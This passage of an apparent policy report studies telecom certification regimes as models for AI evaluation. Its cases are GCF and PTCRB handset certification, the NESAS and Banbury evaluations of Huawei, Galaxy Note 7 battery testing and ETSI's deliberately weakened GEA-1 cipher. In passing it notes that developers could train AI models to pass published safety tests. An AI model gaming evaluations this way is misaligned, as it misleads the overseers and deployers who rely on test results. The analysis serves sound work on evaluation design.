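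PTCRB also controls its laboratories more tightly. It says its testing is done by vetted third parties, and PTCRB's *Test Labs* lists accreditation, a formal audit and periodic comparative testing among several laboratories. A laboratory that falls short can be put on probation or lose its authorisation, and one that fails repeatedly must reapply from the beginning. GCF reached a similar conclusion about quality rather late. Kevin Spalding, who founded a company that runs field trials, recalls in the anniversary booklet that test methods differed between providers. GCF asked an independent consultant to investigate, then appointed its first full-time quality manager in 2019, twenty years after the London meeting. Spalding's company had a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but GCF's decision to create the post suggests that the problem was real.

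### When the software changes

A certificate describes a phone as it was on the day of the test, but manufacturers keep changing its software for years. According to CAICT, a Global Certification Forum (GCF) certificate has no time limit. GCF records updates, but its public list of certified routers, *Router & FWA Certifications*, shows only the date of the original certification, so the public cannot tell from the list whether anyone has tested the version now on sale. Operators that belong to GCF can log in to see new and updated certifications.

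PTCRB has a separate procedure for keeping a phone's certificate after an engineering change. The manufacturer files a request, a laboratory reviews the change, and test results follow. PTCRB has specific provisions for changes to the user interface and security updates to the operating system. It also has rules for the software version number that forms part of a phone's identity on the network, so that operators can see which version the phone is running. Operators care whether a phone still makes calls after an update, but the American radio regulator is concerned with interference. It requires no new filing for software changes that don't affect a transmitter's radio emissions, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

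Both schemes avoid repeating every test after every change. GCF also lets a chip maker certify a chip, so that a manufacturer building it into a phone can reuse the results and repeat only the tests that the integration might affect. This saves a lot of money, and it works because engineers can usually tell which functions a change affects. AI deployers would want similar savings, since many of their products run on the same few models. But to reuse a model's evaluation results, someone would have to know which of its behaviours stay the same after further training or under new instructions.

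### What operators still tested themselves

Before GCF, each operator ran its own tests on the phones it planned to introduce, so a manufacturer that sold to five operators might go through five programmes. GCF offered to replace these with a common certificate, under the slogan "Test once, use anywhere". This helps to explain why manufacturers came round to the scheme, since their realistic alternative was separate testing by every large customer.

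Operators never entirely gave up their own acceptance tests. In its 2017 brochure, the Global Certification Forum (GCF) estimates that certification can cut an operator's internal testing costs by up to 80%. This figure is promotional and an upper limit, so it is mainly evidence that even GCF expected operators to keep some of their own tests. The brochure advises operators to spend the savings on what sets their services apart rather than on duplicating GCF's work. Chris Schmidt, who worked at Verizon, recalls that operators like Verizon often required tests in their own laboratories regardless of what testing another body had done. Verizon joined GCF in 2011, as it moved to 4G, and Schmidt says that joining lowered its certification costs considerably.

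The operators with the best laboratories treated the certificate as a minimum standard. Small operators with few or no testing resources had to rely on it more, and GCF offered them associate membership. AI deployers would probably divide in the same way. Large banks would run further tests on a certified model, while smaller firms would take the certificate at face value and depend on the large ones to notice and publicize a false pass.

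The parallel with AI is weaker when it comes to developers' motives. Phone manufacturers accepted common tests partly to avoid many separate ones. An AI developer whose customers do little safety testing of their own doesn't face that burden, so customers might have to start testing separately before developers saw any advantage in a joint scheme.

### How operators gained and lost leverage

Operators could make a voluntary certificate matter because in many countries they also sold phones in their own stores and cut the price for customers who signed a contract. A phone that the large operators declined to stock lost much of its market, even though European law required them to connect it if a customer brought one. CAICT still describes GCF certification as a requirement for products sold to GCF's operators, although the scheme is formally voluntary.

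Operators seem to have used this power gently at first. GCF certified its first phone, the Nokia 6210, on 17 May 2000, less than six weeks after the R&TTE Directive took effect. But only Nokia and Motorola certified any phones that year, for a total of 12 models. According to the anniversary booklet, the number rose to 119 devices in 2004, the first year Samsung appears among the certifying brands. Operators had presumably been selling uncertified phones in the meantime. Members can't easily apply a shared rule to stock only certified products while popular products lack the certificate.

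Direct sales then weakened the operators' position. When a customer buys a phone from its manufacturer or an online shop, the operator supplies only the SIM card, so it cannot put pressure on the manufacturer by refusing to buy the phone. In 2015 Jolly listed certifying all devices, whatever the sales channel, as one of GCF's objectives, which implies that some manufacturers selling outside the operators' channels were not getting their devices certified. The 2017 brochure offered operators only "a level of assurance" about phones on the open market. In the introduction to its anniversary booklet, GCF acknowledges that retail and internet sales have reduced the reliance on operators.

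The scheme survived, and GCF's manufacturer membership grew from 88 in November 2015 to 170 in April 2024, while the number of operators stood at 127 on both dates. Manufacturers had their own reasons to stay, since one set of tests helps them sell in many countries and a phone that drops calls damages their brand. Nielsen reports that all modems are now designed to meet GCF's requirements, so much of a phone's conformity comes with its chip. Some of the growth had little to do with phones. In 2023, wireless modules, which connect things such as meters and vehicles, outnumbered consumer phones for the first time.

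This suggests that a certification scheme can outlive the pressure that created it. But manufacturers helped choose the tests and saved money by staying, so their participation is weak evidence that the scheme could have made them accept a costly test that only the operators wanted. AI developers already sell directly to the public, so a deployer consortium would start roughly where telecom operators ended up, with influence over what large companies buy and very little over what everybody else uses.

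### How credible the certificate is

The regime does well on competence. Accredited laboratories run its tests, which are based on detailed specifications and validated before they count. The uneven practice GCF had to address in 2019 shows that accreditation alone did not make laboratories interchangeable, but the people involved could still find the faults they were looking for.

Testers had easy access to what they needed, because they could check interworking from the signals that a finished phone exchanges with a network. The tests that apply depend on the manufacturer's list of features, so an omission could hide a problem, but an operator that suspected one could buy the phone and test it.

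Independence is harder to judge. GCF allows manufacturers to use their own assessors and accredited laboratories. For field trials, it accepts an in-house team under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, although a commercial laboratory must meet ISO/IEC 17025. Existing members also approve new applications for membership. PTCRB's testing is more independent because it relies on outside laboratories. The rivalry between operators and manufacturers is GCF's main protection against a self-serving manufacturer. Operators receive notice of every certificate, and a bad phone soon causes complaints on their networks. This safeguard works only for faults that operators can see and have a reason to report.

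The consequence was commercial, and its strength varied with the sales channel. PTCRB also has procedures for violations and can put a manufacturer on probation, but it is unclear how often either scheme has punished anyone. Nielsen gives figures for certified devices (more than 9,000), manufacturers, laboratories and test cases, but none for withdrawn certificates or successful challenges. Without figures for those, nobody can estimate how many false passes the scheme let through or tell whether the operators' right to object was more than a formality.

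It is also unclear how much GCF contributed to phones working across networks. They kept working after Europe abolished type approval, which at least shows that the state's tests were not indispensable. But manufacturers might have achieved much of this without a joint scheme, since they too needed phones to work across networks and a few chip makers came to supply the essential parts. Certification is more clearly responsible for the cost savings.

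Above all, operators gained directly from interworking, which brought them calls, roaming revenue and fewer complaints, so GCF and PTCRB tested for something their members already wanted. A deployer has a similar interest in a model that does its job reliably, but has much less to gain from a test of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

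## A paired comparison: network equipment judged by an industry scheme and by a state-supervised laboratory

Operators could run handset certification without the state partly because customers soon complain when a phone doesn't work on a network. Security is harder to leave to the market, because a base station with badly written software can work well until somebody attacks it.

Around 2020, two regimes examined the security of base stations made by the Chinese company Huawei. One was a voluntary industry scheme run by GSMA, the operators' trade association. The other was a laboratory in Banbury, England, that Huawei owned and British cybersecurity officials supervised. Huawei met every requirement of the industry scheme's first audit, while the officials could offer only limited assurance about its equipment. The two evaluations covered the same manufacturer under different sponsors, although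 nobody designed them as an experiment.

### How the industry scheme works

GSMA approved the first version of its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) in September 2019. According to GSMA's official overview, *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2023), one motive was to spare manufacturers and operators security rules that differed from country to country. The group that maintains the specifications includes representatives of operators, manufacturers, auditors and test laboratories.

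A manufacturer first describes how it designs, builds and maintains its products, compares those processes with the scheme's requirements, and signs a claim that they conform. It then picks one of two auditing firms that GSMA has appointed by open tender. The auditors read the documentation, visit the development sites, and judge whether the processes are adequate and whether staff follow them. Failing one requirement means failing the audit, and a pass lasts at most two years.

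The manufacturer and the auditors must both agree on and sign the full report. GSMA gets a copy but does not review it, and the manufacturer decides who else may read it. If the manufacturer has passed, GSMA may publish a summary. *GSM Association NESAS Audit Report* (Araby, Persson and colleagues, 2020), the summary for Huawei's 4G and 5G base stations, is two pages long. Four auditors from the firm atsec conducted the audit from 23 to 27 March 2020 and marked Huawei compliant on all 20 requirements. These included source code review, an automated build process and control of the build environment, meaning the machines and tools that turn source code into working software.

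A manufacturer can send a product to a laboratory only after passing the audit. Anyone may own the laboratory, but it must have ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and show that it can run the scheme's tests. The laboratory first looks for evidence that the manufacturer used the audited processes to build this product. If the manufacturer cannot supply evidence for a requirement, it may give a reason instead.

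The laboratory then tests the product itself against security assurance specifications. 3GPP writes most of those relevant to mobile networks. Each lists security requirements and test cases for a type of equipment, based on a model of the likely threats, and prescribes how to set up the equipment. When Ericsson submitted a 5G base station in 2025, for example, the laboratory used a general catalogue for all network equipment and a specification for 5G base stations, as atsec's *NESAS Product Evaluations* records.

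Handset certification ends with a product on a list of certified phones, but under NESAS each operator decides whether a product is secure enough for its network. The laboratory writes up its results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, and gives the report to the manufacturer, which can pass it on to operators. The report applies to one release of the product, so a new release needs a new evaluation.

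The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and contracts with it directly. The manufacturer apparently pays for the audit too, since GSMA describes the single audit as replacing those that manufacturers would otherwise have to "host and fund" for separate operators and regulators. The audit firm may have other business with the same customers. The auditor atsec also tests products and sells readiness assessments to companies preparing for NESAS, according to its *Telecommunication Industry*. Such arrangements are common in commercial auditing, and experiments in other industries have measured the effects of having the audited company pay.

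GSMA also runs a procedure for disputes over how someone has interpreted or applied the rules. Each side names one member of a panel, and those two choose a third. The panel decides by majority and can impose sanctions, including revoking a product's evaluation or a laboratory's accreditation. An operator can use the procedure to challenge an audit. But the panel doesn't handle disagreements about the facts or findings in a product evaluation. The laboratory and the manufacturer have to settle those between themselves, and the operator that will depend on the product has no formal role.

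### Four manufacturers, four passes

In 2020 GSMA announced that Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had passed the process audit. Its chief technology officer, Alex Sinclair, called this an "important first step". Huawei (2020) later reported that its 4G and 5G base stations had gone through 3GPP's security tests at DEKRA, a European test laboratory, and that it was the first manufacturer to complete the whole evaluation.

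Eric Priezkalns, a former risk director at a national telecoms company, was sceptical of the audit. In Commsrisk's *Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson and Nokia Pass GSMA Security Audit*, he noted that Huawei was a major sponsor of GSMA. GSMA had just cut a fifth of its staff because it had to cancel Mobile World Congress, the trade show that brought in most of its revenue. The United States was trying to drive Huawei out of its allies' networks, and Priezkalns expected trade bodies to want every manufacturer to pass. He also objected that manufacturers could choose whether customers saw the test results.

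The suspicion is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence that sponsorship affected the audit. GSMA did not itself judge the evidence, and Huawei's rivals passed too. Four passes could mean that the audit was easy, or that four large companies had prepared well. Because GSMA publishes summaries only for manufacturers that pass, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the four failed a first attempt.

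### The laboratory in Banbury

Britain had been examining Huawei's products for much longer. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government, which wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei equipment in critical networks. Huawei owns the centre and agrees its budget each year. The staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020, need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services and have access to Huawei's source code.

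Since 2014 an oversight board has monitored the centre's competence and independence. Its chair is the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its deputy chair is a senior Huawei executive, and BT and Vodafone have sat on it alongside government officials. The members try to reach consensus, but GCHQ has the final say. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes these arrangements, under which GCHQ also leads the appointment of the centre's senior staff and the NCSC chooses which products the centre evaluates.

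The centre sends its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw is of national significance, the centre can temporarily withhold the details from Huawei, as it did in 2019. In an annual audit paid for by the government, Ernst & Young checks whether the centre can work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors have found mostly minor problems. In 2020, for instance, Huawei missed the agreed deadline on six of the centre's nine hardware requests.

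This regime was not always severe. The board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated".

### From limited assurance to "no overall improvement"

Two years later the board changed its mind and said it could give only limited assurance that all the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. Reading source code is useful only if it matches the binary, the compiled version that runs on the equipment in the network, so the centre's engineers tried to rebuild Huawei's products from source and compare the results. The board's *Annual Report 2018* explains that Huawei's build process could not reliably reproduce its own software, a problem common to several product lines. Huawei's products also contained security-critical software from other companies, and support for that software would end before the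 products reached the end of their lives.

The board's *Annual Report 2019*, published the following year, gave much more detailed findings. The board had asked the centre to compare two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, to see whether the company's improvement programme was working. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had six copies, a real improvement, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

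The centre also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory, a common source of security holes. Huawei's own rules required safe versions of these functions, but on a board that processed traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of them used unsafe versions. Some code even redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so that a reviewer would see the safe name while the equipment ran the unsafe function. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it. It attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them.

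Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its software engineering. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said the findings showed that the British arrangement was working properly, and called for higher common standards across the industry.

The board repeated its limited assurance in its *Annual Report 2020*, which covers the centre's work in 2019. The centre had found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to contain the risk. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major problem in doing so. But the centre had now matched source code to binaries for eight product builds.

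The report on 2020, the year of the first NESAS passes, was milder. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and had made good progress in replacing an outdated operating system. Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the software quality the NCSC expected. The board dropped the phrase "limited assurance" and expected to give better assurance if a new telecoms security law worked as intended.

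### Why the verdicts differed

Timing may explain part of the difference. atsec's auditors looked at the processes behind version 20B of the base station software, while the detailed British comparison used versions available in 2018. Huawei had time to improve, and the board credited it with a better build process for specific products used in Britain. But given the board's verdict on 2020, the underlying problems are unlikely to have been fixed by the time of the audit.

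The regimes also had different requirements. None of the 20 in the 2020 NESAS audit was specifically about third-party components, which were among the board's main complaints. *ZTE passes GSMA NESAS 2.1 audit* (VanillaPlus, 2022) reports that GSMA had added such a requirement by 2022, so the industry scheme did improve. Both regimes covered source code review and the build environment. Huawei passed the NESAS requirements on both, although in 2018 the board had described the company's control of build environments as poor and sometimes non-existent.

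The depth of the check probably mattered here. In June 2018 the board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where the company presented its process for managing software components and some high-level evidence that staff followed it. The NCSC's team then picked OpenSSL and asked for searches of the live development database. The searches found an unmanageable number of approved versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. An auditor who had stopped at the presentation might well have marked the process compliant. The full report by atsec's auditors is confidential, so it is unknown how far they went, but they had five days, while the centre in Banbury had been studying Huawei's code for years.

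Confidentiality may also make the verdicts seem more different than they were. A full NESAS audit report contains recommendations, and atsec's may have been blunt. The public sees only the two-page summary and, for products, little more than the company, version, laboratory, date and specification listed in GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme Conformance Results*. In Britain, by contrast, the government published counts of unsafe function calls in a report that Huawei's representatives on the board had approved.

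Huawei paid for the stricter British regime but did not control the evaluation, so funding alone cannot explain the difference. The NCSC chose the products and took the lead in appointing the managers, and operators received the results without having to ask Huawei. Under NESAS, the manufacturer chose the auditor and the laboratory and controlled who read their reports. A consortium of AI deployers could therefore let developers pay for evaluations, as long as someone else chose the evaluators and received the results.

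All these differences occurred together, so a single pair of cases cannot show which mattered most. It also cannot show that states generally evaluate better than industry. The centre examined only Huawei, and nobody knows what the same examination would have found in Ericsson's or Nokia's code. Those running the British regime were satisfied in 2016, even though GCHQ had been demanding since 2010 proper configuration management (control over which versions of code and tools go into a product).

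One case does, however, show that a manufacturer can pass every requirement of an industry audit of its engineering while government-supervised specialists with access to its source code find serious and systematic defects in that engineering.

### The case for a modest baseline

Huawei's pass may have been correct on GSMA's terms, because GSMA claimed fairly little about what a pass meant. It describes NESAS as a common baseline to which operators and national agencies can add their own requirements. The overview states that the scheme does not certify anyone and cannot guarantee the absence of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. The scheme also excludes the security of connections between different pieces of equipment.

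The British approach would be hard to scale. It took about 40 vetted specialists to cover one manufacturer in one country. In 2019 they had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, and they could not rely on work done abroad because Huawei had not shown that other countries used the same software. Few governments could do this for every supplier, and no small operator could. A cheaper, less thorough audit may improve more products if most manufacturers accept it.

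Thorough evaluation did not guarantee that buyers would act on it either. One British operator deployed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, on the understanding that the operator would upgrade to the next version. When the board reported in 2018, the operator had not moved to a version that the centre could evaluate. The operators had some of the best information available about their supplier, but replacing equipment is expensive. Companies that have built an AI model into their operations would be similarly tempted to keep using it despite problems with its evaluation.

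When a scheme sets a modest baseline, people read more into a "pass" than the scheme's designers intended. Huawei called NESAS "authoritative" and said that its tests allowed the security of network products to be "objectively measured". A minister or a small operator may never read the list of exclusions. All four manufacturers passed the first audits, so the result did not help buyers choose between them.

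AI deployers would probably begin with something like NESAS, because developers could accept an audit of their processes without handing over much. Getting the access the Banbury centre had would take more leverage. Huawei opened its source code to engineers whom the British government vetted and supervised, as part of an arrangement that kept its equipment in British networks. A large enough group of corporate customers might be able to demand similar access from an AI developer, but NESAS provides no example of operators making such a demand together.

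### Certification added, publication stopped

Huawei's base stations passed again under a revised version of NESAS in April 2021 (Araby, Paramatmuni and Jiang, *GSM Association NESAS Audit Report*, 2021), and the company underwent another audit in September 2023 (Paramatmuni and Cheng, *GSMA Network Equipment Security Assurance Summary Audit Report*, 2023). Both audits were again done by atsec. In February 2025, GSMA issued a new version of the audit method, *NESAS Assessment Methodology for Vendor Development and Product Lifecycle Processes* (2025).

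GSMA designed the scheme so that governments could build certification on top of it. It licenses the documents to official bodies for use in their own rules, and says a state would only have to add a certification body. GSMA's *Product and Evidence Evaluation Methodology* (2022) already refers to such a body, to which the manufacturer submits its evidence. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, now runs a scheme of this kind. In April 2026 atsec listed an evaluation, under the BSI scheme, of 5G core network software from the American manufacturer Mavenir. In 2021 the European Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to prepare a certification scheme for 5G, and ENISA took NESAS as one of its starting points.

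This combination gives the final decision to a public authority, which NESAS did not do. But the laboratory tested Mavenir's software against the same family of 3GPP specifications that the industry scheme uses. A certificate can make those tests more trustworthy, but it doesn't help them detect defects they would otherwise miss.

The British regime has become less visible. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027, because the NCSC feared that new American sanctions would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about some products. The oversight board had no input into the decision. The board's reports then stopped appearing. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, decided in 2021 not to release the annual report, and it was unclear whether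 the board still produced one, although the centre in Banbury was still operating. Without those reports, outsiders can't compare Huawei's later NESAS audits with what the centre has found since.

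## Case reports: telecom evaluations that gave false assurance

Huawei passed an audit that was less thorough than the examination by engineers in Banbury, though it is hard to say what harm, if any, resulted. Other failures in telecoms are easier to trace. Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 passed its battery tests in 2016, but some of the phones then caught fire. In 1998, experts at ETSI approved a cipher for mobile data that was about 17 million times easier to break than its key length suggested. For decades, operators linked their networks through SS7, a signalling system with no built-in check on who was sending commands.

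### The Galaxy Note 7's batteries

In the mid-2000s, as cheap, badly made batteries reached the American market, the wireless industry set up a certification programme. Consumerist's *Samsung Did Test Galaxy Note 7 Batteries Before Selling Phones* explains that the major US carriers would sell a phone only if its manufacturer had tested the battery at a laboratory certified by CTIA, the trade association behind PTCRB.

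This was close to what AI deployers might build. The buyers imposed the requirement and helped to run the programme. CTIA and the operator AT&T led its working group's meeting in April 2014, according to the host, the testing company UL (2014). More than 40 makers of phones, tablets and batteries took part. The carriers also stood to benefit from good tests. In a presentation published by the US telecoms regulator, CTIA listed the purposes of its certification work as more satisfied customers, fewer service calls and returns, and cheaper acceptance testing for carriers.

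Manufacturers could choose among 28 certified laboratories. Samsung used its own, which had been testing batteries since 2009, and CTIA said no other manufacturer used its own laboratory for certification. According to IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab*, Samsung's laboratory found no problem in the original phones or the replacements. Apple used outside laboratories. Toh (2016) reports in *Samsung Reportedly Self-Tested Its Galaxy Note 7 Batteries* that Motorola tested in-house and then sent its components to an outside laboratory for certification.

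Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 went on sale in August 2016, and some units soon caught fire. Samsung replaced the phones with ones containing another supplier's batteries, but some of the replacements caught fire too. The company stopped making the phone in October. MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017) puts the recall at 2.5 million devices.

### Conflict of interest or the limits of testing

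Samsung's own laboratory tested the phone, which raises an obvious suspicion that it was lenient. Eddie Forouzan, who sat on the committee that developed the battery standard, warned that letting manufacturers test their own phones was risky. CTIA's chief technology officer, Tom Sawanobori, said the association checked that laboratories had qualified staff and worked free of manufacturers' influence, in separate facilities under separate control. Others in the industry said in-house testing was common because it protects trade secrets and gets products out faster.

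The physical evidence complicates the suspicion. *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis* (White, 2017) presents the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Samsung hired to investigate. In the original phones, the pouch around each battery cell was too small for the electrodes inside, which damaged the windings of the negative electrode at one corner. Samsung and Exponent found this damage in every cell of this type that they examined.

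Opening almost any cell would have revealed the fault, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain why the laboratory missed it. But most of the phones never caught fire, so a laboratory could have charged and heated a few without seeing anything unusual. The director of another certified laboratory, in South Korea, described testing batteries this way, both alone and inside a phone, at temperatures that simulate summer. If the procedure did not require anyone to look for damaged windings, an independent laboratory might also have passed the phone.

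The replacement phones failed differently. Exponent initially found nothing wrong with the other supplier's cells, but cells that this supplier made later had a defect that the early ones lacked. Poorly controlled welding had left sharp bumps on the positive tab, some tall enough to reach the negative electrode opposite. As the battery charged and discharged, its normal swelling and shrinking pushed the bumps into that electrode and caused a short circuit. Some cells also lacked a piece of protective tape. MPR News reports that Samsung blamed the faults partly on the rush to replace the first phones.

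The limits of sample testing explain this case well. Exponent was already looking for battery faults and still cleared the early cells, apparently correctly. A certificate based on those cells would have been accurate on the day of the test but wrong a few weeks later.

Small samples also tend to miss rare faults, even when production does not change. If a fraction *p* of cells is defective, the chance that a random sample of *n* cells contains no defective one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one cell in a thousand has a dangerous weld, a laboratory that opens 50 cells will miss the problem about 95% of the time, and would have to open about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Factory controls protect against such a fault better than a more honest laboratory would.

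It is still an awkward coincidence that the only manufacturer certifying its own batteries had the only serious failure. Sawanobori said that CTIA had certified more than 1,500 batteries and that this was its first issue. But Samsung is one of the largest phone makers. If it accounted for a fifth of the certified batteries, a single random failure would have a one-in-five chance of being Samsung's. Samsung's laboratory had also been certifying batteries for seven years. A test of the same cells at an independent certified laboratory would have come closest to settling the matter, but nobody has published one.

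Ownership may also have mattered even if no one was dishonest. MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7's Fiery End* points out that all the batteries had a very thin separator between the electrodes. Samsung's mobile chief, D. J. Koh, acknowledged that the company had set the target for the battery specifications and failed to catch the resulting problems. Testers who work for the company that chose a design may share its assumptions and fail to question them. An AI developer's own evaluators could have the same blind spot, and so could outside evaluators who run only the tests that the developer suggests.

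### What changed after the fires

Samsung (2017) introduced an eight-point battery check that included X-ray inspection, and appointed outside scientists as advisers. These measures addressed the actual problem, because X-rays can reveal battery defects that charging a phone does not.

The common standard took much longer to change. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that the industry's voluntary standards were inadequate, according to IndustryWeek's *Samsung Note 7 Battery Fires Reveal Flawed Safeguards, US Says* (2017). Engineers had written them in 2006 and last revised them in 2011. IEEE, the engineering association responsible for the phone battery standard, authorised a revision in February 2018 and published it in August 2021, five years after the Note 7 went on sale (IEEE, 2021).

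The regulator had too few staff to take over. Kaye (2017) observed in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* that Samsung had put more people on this one problem than the whole commission employed. Kaye also credited Samsung and the carriers with a 97% response to the recall, far better than usual. Carriers that sell a product are well placed to get it back, and deployers could help in the same way if a developer had to withdraw a model.

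By May 2026, battery laboratories needed auditors who were free of commercial and financial pressures that might affect their work and who had experience inspecting battery factories or similar processes. CTIA Certification's *Policies and Procedures for Authorized Test Labs* (2026) also requires the laboratories to attend every meeting of the battery working group or lose their authorisation for a year. But a committee audits them off-site, while an expert visits the laboratories that measure phones' antenna performance, which seems odd because it was the battery that caught fire.

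### How ETSI approved GEA-1

A battery fire is obvious, but nobody notices a weak cipher from using a phone, because calls and downloads work just as well while someone is intercepting them.

In the late 1990s the GSM community was adding GPRS, a data service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. GPRS needed a cipher to protect the radio link between phone and network, and ETSI gave the job to its Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE). Unlike ETSI's ordinary committees, SAGE was a closed group with appointed members. Six organisations split into a design team and an evaluation team and finished the cipher, now called GEA-1, in May 1998.

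The effort put into evaluating GEA-1 looks respectable. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) records about 150 working days on evaluation, against 205 on design. The evaluators analysed the cipher's mathematics and ran many statistical tests to check that its output looked random, and it passed them all. They concluded, with the agreement of every member of SAGE, that GEA-1 gave "an adequate level of security" against eavesdropping "within this operational context".

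Outsiders could not check this, because ETSI released the specification only to companies that needed it and had signed a confidentiality agreement. Four manufacturers took part in a preliminary review, but they received a modified version and assessed only its complexity and speed. SAGE never released the evaluation report. The two teams were also not very independent of each other, since they cooperated more closely in the third of the project's four phases and discussed the final, minor changes together.

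### Forty bits instead of sixty-four

GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, so an attacker should have to try up to 2⁶⁴ keys. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design from an anonymous source and found a much faster attack (*Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, 2021).

GEA-1 uses the key to set the starting positions of three shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at a time and feed back into themselves. It combines their outputs into a stream of bits that masks the message. Two of the registers, with 31 and 33 bits, should together have nearly 2⁶⁴ possible starting positions, but the way the cipher loads the key allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can search these using a precomputed table of 44.5 GiB, which fits on an ordinary computer. The attack also requires 65 bits of the masking stream, which the attacker can work out from predictable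 parts of internet traffic.

Each extra bit doubles the work, so 64 bits require 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, times as much work as 40 bits. A computer that could get through 2⁴⁰ possibilities in an hour would need about 1,900 years for 2⁶⁴.

Beierle and colleagues think the weakness is deliberate. They generated a million random alternatives for the two registers, and none lost nearly as much strength. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) quotes Beierle comparing the odds of this happening by chance to those of getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row.

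The likely motive was to satisfy export controls. In the 1990s many governments restricted trade in strong encryption, and the operators wanted a cipher they could use worldwide. ETSI's designers therefore had to make GEA-1 "generally exportable" and as strong as possible within that limit. Each SAGE member consulted its national authority, and six authorities confirmed that the cipher was exportable in principle.

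None of them published the strength they would accept. Beierle and colleagues point to a French decree of 1998 that relaxed the rules for ciphers an attacker could break in at most 2⁴⁰ trials. The number fits very well, but the legal match is weaker, because that exemption covered use and import but not supply or export, and another clause exempted civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption altogether. The decree makes 40 bits a plausible official threshold, but it does not prove that France or anyone else demanded it.

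If this account is right, the evaluators probably did not overlook the weakness. Their requirements already limited the cipher's strength, so "adequate" meant adequate within that limit. Operators' customers bore the risk but never learned of the limit. They needed to see the requirement and the evaluation report, and better testers would not have helped them. But the states that could have insisted on publication wanted the cipher weak.

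A consortium of AI deployers could make the same kind of bargain. Members might want a safety threshold that doesn't delay products they have already promised to customers, and then call models that meet it "adequate." If the consortium published the threshold and the reasons for it, outsiders could judge the compromise.

### The same group had done it before

SAGE had designed a cipher of this kind before GEA-1. The original GSM cipher for calls, A5/1, was meant for operators in Europe and in the Western countries that coordinated Cold War export controls. As GSM spread, the operators' memorandum group asked SAGE for a second cipher, A5/2, that operators elsewhere could use. SAGE delivered it in March 1993, two months early.

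Evaluating the GSM cipher A5/2 took more effort than designing it. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) states that the evaluators found nothing an eavesdropper could exploit in a practical attack. They kept their detailed report secret. Barkan, Biham and Keller later recovered the key on a personal computer in less than a second, from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation.

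The industry learned something from this. 3GPP's *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999) acknowledged that a cipher built into so many devices is very hard to keep secret, and that users have more reason to trust one that has survived public review. When SAGE's experts produced the next ciphers for GSM calls and data, A5/3 and GEA3, 3GPP agreed to open publication of the specifications and the report on the ciphers' design and evaluation.

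A good cipher stays secure even when the attacker knows everything except the key, but publishing the exact questions in an AI safety test lets developers train their models to pass it. An AI consortium would therefore probably have to keep some test items secret, but that would not justify hiding what the test measures, where the threshold lies or what the evaluators found.

### The ban that nobody tested

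In 2011, security researchers Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette announced that they had reverse-engineered the GPRS ciphers, and they broke GEA-1 on stage in under 15 minutes. ETSI prohibited phones from supporting GEA-1 in 2013.

Manufacturers kept including GEA-1 in phones after the standards prohibited it. Beierle and colleagues tested a range of phones, including models that Apple, Samsung, Huawei and OnePlus released between 2016 and 2018, and all of them still accepted GEA-1. Handset certification had no test for the prohibition. After the researchers reported the problem to GSMA, the Global Certification Forum added a conformance test and a field trial, which became available in January 2021, more than seven years after the ban.

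The remaining danger was small by then. In a survey of 100 operators that Beierle and colleagues cite, none preferred GEA-1, though 38 preferred no encryption. An attacker with a fake base station could still make some phones fall back to GEA-1, then use it to recover the key to an earlier, better-protected session. The greatest exposure had come in the early 2000s, when most internet traffic had no other encryption and a passive eavesdropper could have read all such traffic on a network that used GEA-1.

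Certification worked rather well in this part of the case. The forum acted quickly once somebody told it what to test, and it could make manufacturers take notice. But no operator had asked for the test earlier, presumably because a phone that supports an obsolete cipher causes no complaints.

### SS7: when the operators were the weak party

The assurance in the battery and cipher cases came from product evaluations, while in the SS7 case it came from the system's reputation as a private network among trusted companies.

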